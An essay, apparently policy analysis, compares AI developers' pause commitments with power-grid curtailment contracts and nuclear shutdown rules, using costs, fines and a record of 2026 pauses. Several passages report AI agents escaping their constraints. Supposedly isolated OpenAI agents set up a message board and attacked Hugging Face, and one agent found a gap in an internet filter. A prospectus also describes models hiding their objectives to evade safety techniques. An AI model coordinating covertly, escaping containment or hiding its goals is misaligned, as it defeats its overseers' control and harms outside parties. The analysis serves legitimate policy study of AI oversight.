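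Financial incentives predict the behavior of large groups better than that of individuals. PJM's emergency programs cover more than 20,000 locations, so the unusual ones average out. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and one chief executive's convictions could outweigh the financial incentives. Some of these companies also have duties besides profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors. These arrangements make Anthropic different from a steelworks, but the duty to balance is loose and did not prevent the company from removing its pause clause.

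A handful of AI developers is also easier to watch. PJM doesn't publish results by contract, so a factory that ignores a call to cut power stays anonymous. If a leading developer openly broke a commitment to stop, it would probably be in the news within hours.

The small number of developers has a drawback, though. A grid gets two-thirds of the benefit from two-thirds of the promised cuts, but if three AI developers stop at a dangerous threshold and a fourth carries on, much of the danger may remain. If each of the four had a two-in-three chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all four would stop is about 20 percent. In practice they would watch each other, and some of their written commitments depend on what rivals do. This makes it more likely that they all stop, but also more likely that none does.

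### Is a stop commitment the same kind of choice?

The Ohio plant receives an availability payment for promising to switch off, even if it is never called on to do so. A developer also gets something for its promise. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic keeps those recruits even if it never has to stop anything. Techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's value at about $4 billion when it promised to pause if its models outran its safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that by November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

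Reputation could also serve as a penalty. Amodei thinks people underestimate how strongly competition for staff and customers rewards good behavior. He may be right about staff, since researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. Customers seem to care less. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nobody knows what revenue would have been with the clause still in place, but any penalty from customers was too small to show in these figures.

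The biggest difference from the grid is who declares the emergency. PJM decides when the grid is short of power, and it has told users not to judge for themselves whether cutting their use is worthwhile. An AI developer usually declares its own emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether their policies would pause development if safeguards fell short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic was scored before it removed the pause clause.

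A developer may not be the first to notice its own emergency. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez.

Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it and didn't. In another 506, the technical means existed but no one had the authority to require their use. The database covers things that went wrong, so it mostly leaves out systems that were stopped before they caused harm. Many of the cases also concern deepfakes and fraud, which have little to do with training runs. Still, they suggest that it is common, well beyond the largest developers,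 for no one to be responsible for stopping a system.

One advantage of self-declaration is that a company that announces an emergency already believes there is one, while a factory manager who gets a message from PJM may not. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went beyond what its written rules clearly required. Where developers judge their own triggers, we would therefore expect few openly broken promises and more cases where a trigger is met but nobody declares it.

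Power cuts are also short. PJM's calls last hours and come with a release time, yet a fifth of PG&E's interruptible load left after one busy summer of calls that short. The stops that some AI researchers want are much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days because it had a fixable cause. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and done more testing. A developer that stops because nobody knows how to make a model safe has no such repair to wait for.

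### What stopping and refusing cost

A hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $78 billion, or $1.5 billion a week, illustrates how much a stop could cost. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a slightly higher annual rate for Anthropic, $81 billion. The hypothetical developer's existing products would stay on sale during a stop, but its next model would raise revenue by a third, so each week of delay would cost it $500 million in revenue. Most of its expenses would continue because it has contracts for computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing commitments came to $895.4 billion. The $500 million would therefore be nearly all lost profit, unless the developer could put the idle chips to other use.

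If money is all that counts, the developer stops only when the expected fine is larger than the loss:

fine × chance of having to pay it > weekly loss × weeks stopped

| Length of stop | Revenue lost | Fine needed if payment is certain | Fine needed if the chance is one in four | That fine as a share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | 5% |
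| 6 weeks | $3 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion | 15% |
| 13 weeks | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $26 billion | 33% |
| 52 weeks | $26 billion | $26 billion | $104 billion | 133% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals the loss from 20 minutes of delay, and New York's $3 million for repeat violations equals the loss from an hour. The European Union's maximum of 3 percent of yearly revenue comes to $2.34 billion, the loss from nearly five weeks. A developer certain to pay the European fine would stop for a month to avoid it. If it put the chance of paying at one in four, the fine would justify stopping for only about eight days.

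The European fine is also capped, whereas PJM's penalty grows with every hour that a user stays on. If the developer expects a stop to last longer than five weeks, the fine is too small to make stopping worthwhile. A weekly charge would avoid this problem, but it would have to exceed $500 million a week, or $2 billion if the developer thought it had a three-in-four chance of escaping the charge.

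These figures leave out competition from rivals. A mine that switches off for an evening loses that evening's bitcoin but hardly any ground to its competitors, whereas a developer that stops may lose its lead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival launched first and took 5 percent of the invented developer's revenue for a year, a six-week stop would cost another $3.9 billion, for a total of $6.9 billion. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would need to be $27.6 billion to match that cost, about 12 times the European maximum.

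#### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

Real pauses may set developers back much less than this. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to study Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. They found that the wait delayed superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If these estimates are about right, developers lose little of their lead in a short pause. That makes short pauses more credible, but also weak evidence about whether a developer would accept a stop that set it back by months.

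Refusing can also lead to losses beyond the legal fines. The US government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in June 2026. If a similar order covered half of the invented developer's sales, the developer would lose about $2 billion, nearly as much as from the largest European fine. The threat of such an order may be enough to make a developer comply. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request. The request rested on voluntary agreements, much like a grid operator's public appeal, and OpenAI complied under protest two weeks after the government had acted against Anthropic.

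#### The developer's own share of a disaster

A factory has almost no effect on whether a blackout happens. The Ohio plant's 80 MW is about 0.05 percent of PJM's peak demand, so its manager can ignore a call to switch off and still expect no blackout. A leading AI developer's choice could decide whether a disaster happens, and the developer would suffer from it too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

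Suppose the invented developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The $6.9 billion cost of a six-week stop is less than half a percent of that. If carrying on would raise the company's chance of ruin by more than half a percentage point, and stopping would remove that extra risk, its shareholders should want it to stop even if there were no fine. This incentive is the best reason to doubt that the grid results carry over, because PJM's calculation includes nothing like it.

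That depends on how much a stop would reduce the risk, though, because the disaster may happen anyway if rivals are close behind and equally careless. A stop that removed only a tenth of the added risk would pay for itself only if carrying on raised the chance of ruin by nearly five percentage points. Shareholders can also lose no more than the company is worth, while the public could lose far more. Nolan quotes the prospectus's warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer acting only in its own interest would still take more risk than the public would want, though less than the fines alone suggest.

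### Measuring a stop

PJM can argue about formulas because it has a meter at every site, but AI development has no agreed unit of measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is lower for better models. Developers would agree not to go below a set level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

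Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be useful but easy to game. They say one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains the letter, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as a model beyond it. Pachocki himself listed other problems, including that developers are hard to compare and that models also improve after pretraining.

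It would also be harder to set a baseline for an AI developer. PJM estimates how much power a factory would have used if it had not been asked to cut back, based on the factory's recent days. A developer may train only a few very large models a year, so there are no ordinary days to compare, and only the company knows when it had planned to start the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay set progress back by only 5 to 7 percent of that time.

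Some stops, though, are easy to see. Customers notice within minutes when a developer withdraws a model, and a very large training run uses so many chips that people inside the company would almost certainly notice if it stopped. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. PJM's meter data can arrive 60 days after a call, while an embedded evaluator could ask the engineers about a stop the same day. With only a few companies to cover, this is probably cheaper and quicker than what PJM's market monitor has to do.

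Evaluators would find it much harder than grid operators do to tell whether a stop is due. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes its models as getting better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. An AI system, unlike a furnace, may also resist the halt. The 1,200 or so agents in OpenAI's July test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Perez recounts that they set up a message board and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

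### Reactors that must shut down within hours

The rules for nuclear plants in the United States are much closer to what people want from a stop commitment. A reactor's license lists the conditions for running it, such as which pumps and backup generators must work. If an operator doesn't meet one of these conditions, federal regulations (eCFR) require it to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the license allows.

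If no remedy applies, a standard clause sets the timetable for shutting down. In one version shown by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, operators must begin within one hour, bring the reactor to a low-power state within about 7 hours, and reach hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The missing equipment triggers the shutdown, so nobody has to agree that the plant is dangerous that day. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has long stationed resident inspectors at operating plants, who can see whether a required shutdown has started.

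The rule has exceptions. NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* explains that staff may choose not to enforce a requirement when obeying it would put the plant through an unnecessary disturbance. The operator has to ask, and staff have to assess the risk of continuing, under guidance in NRC's *Appendix F*. The process is still in use, since the commission moved to renew its paperwork in May 2026, according to *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026).

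Some of these exceptions are sensible. NRC's *Issue 59* raises the concern that a forced shutdown can make a plant less safe if the shutdown relies on the broken equipment. A forced stop in AI can do similar harm. The government order of June 2026 also took Mythos 5 away from the small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers that had been using it.

But allowing exceptions also lets operators press for looser rules. In 1994 the NRC found that its staff had been granting exceptions inconsistently, according to the NRC's *Issue 180*. In a 2021 draft, the same industry group proposed giving plants more time in some circumstances to make repairs or ask for relief before starting to shut down (TSTF, 2021). The same pressure led Anthropic to loosen its policy in several steps, but a nuclear operator has to persuade its regulator, and sometimes fails. According to EFMR's *Cumulative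 Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides critical of the NRC, the commission refused the utility Duke a two-year extension for meeting a fire-safety standard because the added risk was at least four times the acceptable level. EFMR also complains that the commission tolerates wider non-compliance without any such analysis.

#### Is this the better guide?

Nuclear operators resemble AI developers more than factories do in several ways. An accident could ruin the operator as well as its neighbors, there are few sites to monitor, and a stop can last for weeks. The regulator can also revoke the operator's license, which is worth far more than any week's profit. *Four Types of Flexibility to Make AI Loads a Compatible Dinner Guest* argues that no payment will persuade a large AI data center to cut its power use, but that a threat to its ability to connect and operate could. The first claim is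 exaggerated, because PJM's payment roughly covers the loss from cutting use at a chip rent of $2 an hour, but the second fits the nuclear case well.

The comparison with reactors fails on two points. It is clear whether a pump works, and engineers have decades of experience with what happens when one doesn't. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which test result means that an AI model is too dangerous to train. The other difference is competition. A 1,000 MW reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses about $1.2 million for each day it is shut, and no rival reactor overtakes it in the meantime. The hypothetical developer loses about $71 million a day and may also lose its lead.

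The nuclear rules are therefore a better guide to what a license could achieve than to what developers will do now, when none needs a license to train a model. Present commitments look more like Edison's contracts in the 1990s, which customers signed without expecting to be told to cut their power use. Amodei has been asking for something closer to the nuclear rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing, and by November he wanted rules that block the training or release of models above certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. This fits the inequality, because a rule that stops every developer at once removes most of what any one of them would lose to rivals by stopping alone.

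### Five predictions and the 2026 record

If the argument from power grids is right, it should predict things that could turn out otherwise.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary stops spare the products that earn the money | A developer withdraws a profitable model without an order | Fits |
| Developers weaken a commitment after it first costs them something | A developer tightens its rules after a costly stop | Wrong for OpenAI so far |
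| Developers leave triggers undeclared more often than they defy declared ones | A developer announces that its trigger is met and carries on | Fits, on little evidence |
| No developer stops alone while rivals carry on | A developer does | Wrong |
| Drills go better than real halts | Real halts match the drills | No public data |

The voluntary stops of 2026 all left released products on sale. Anthropic gave up some future sales by holding back new frontier models, so the prediction fits existing products better than planned ones. Critics think the sacrifice was tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of Anthropic's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85.

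The record on weakened commitments fits the argument less well. Many of Edison's customers left once the calls became expensive. Anthropic dropped its pause clause before it had cost anything, which is worse than predicted. But OpenAI stopped twice and came back with stricter rules. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its most advanced systems only after tightening security. OpenAI may have been able to do this because its problems had clear technical causes. A problem with no known fix would be a harder test of its willingness to stay stopped.

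Undeclared triggers are hard to count because they usually leave no public trace. The closest example is OpenAI's handling of Astra in August, when the company slowed some of the work without saying that its framework required a halt. Embedded evaluators could make this prediction much easier to test if they are free to publish what they find.

The prediction that no developer would stop alone failed within months. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model alone. No fine or order required the delay, so a calculation based only on legal penalties would not have predicted it. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would do Anthropic little harm, and the company could afford to wait,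 having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier. Concern about its own models may also have played a part. A single pause that did little harm isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a stop that lost a developer several months of its lead would count strongly against the argument.

The grid evidence is fairly clear that drills can overstate how well users respond to real calls. PJM's users scored 103 percent in tests but 67 percent in the next summer's calls. OpenAI's new central system can stop a job within seconds of an order, but in September the slow part was deciding how much to stop. IANS reports that OpenAI halted the affected run first and only later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A drill would include that delay if it started with an unexplained alarm, on a date the staff don't know, rather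 than with the order to halt.
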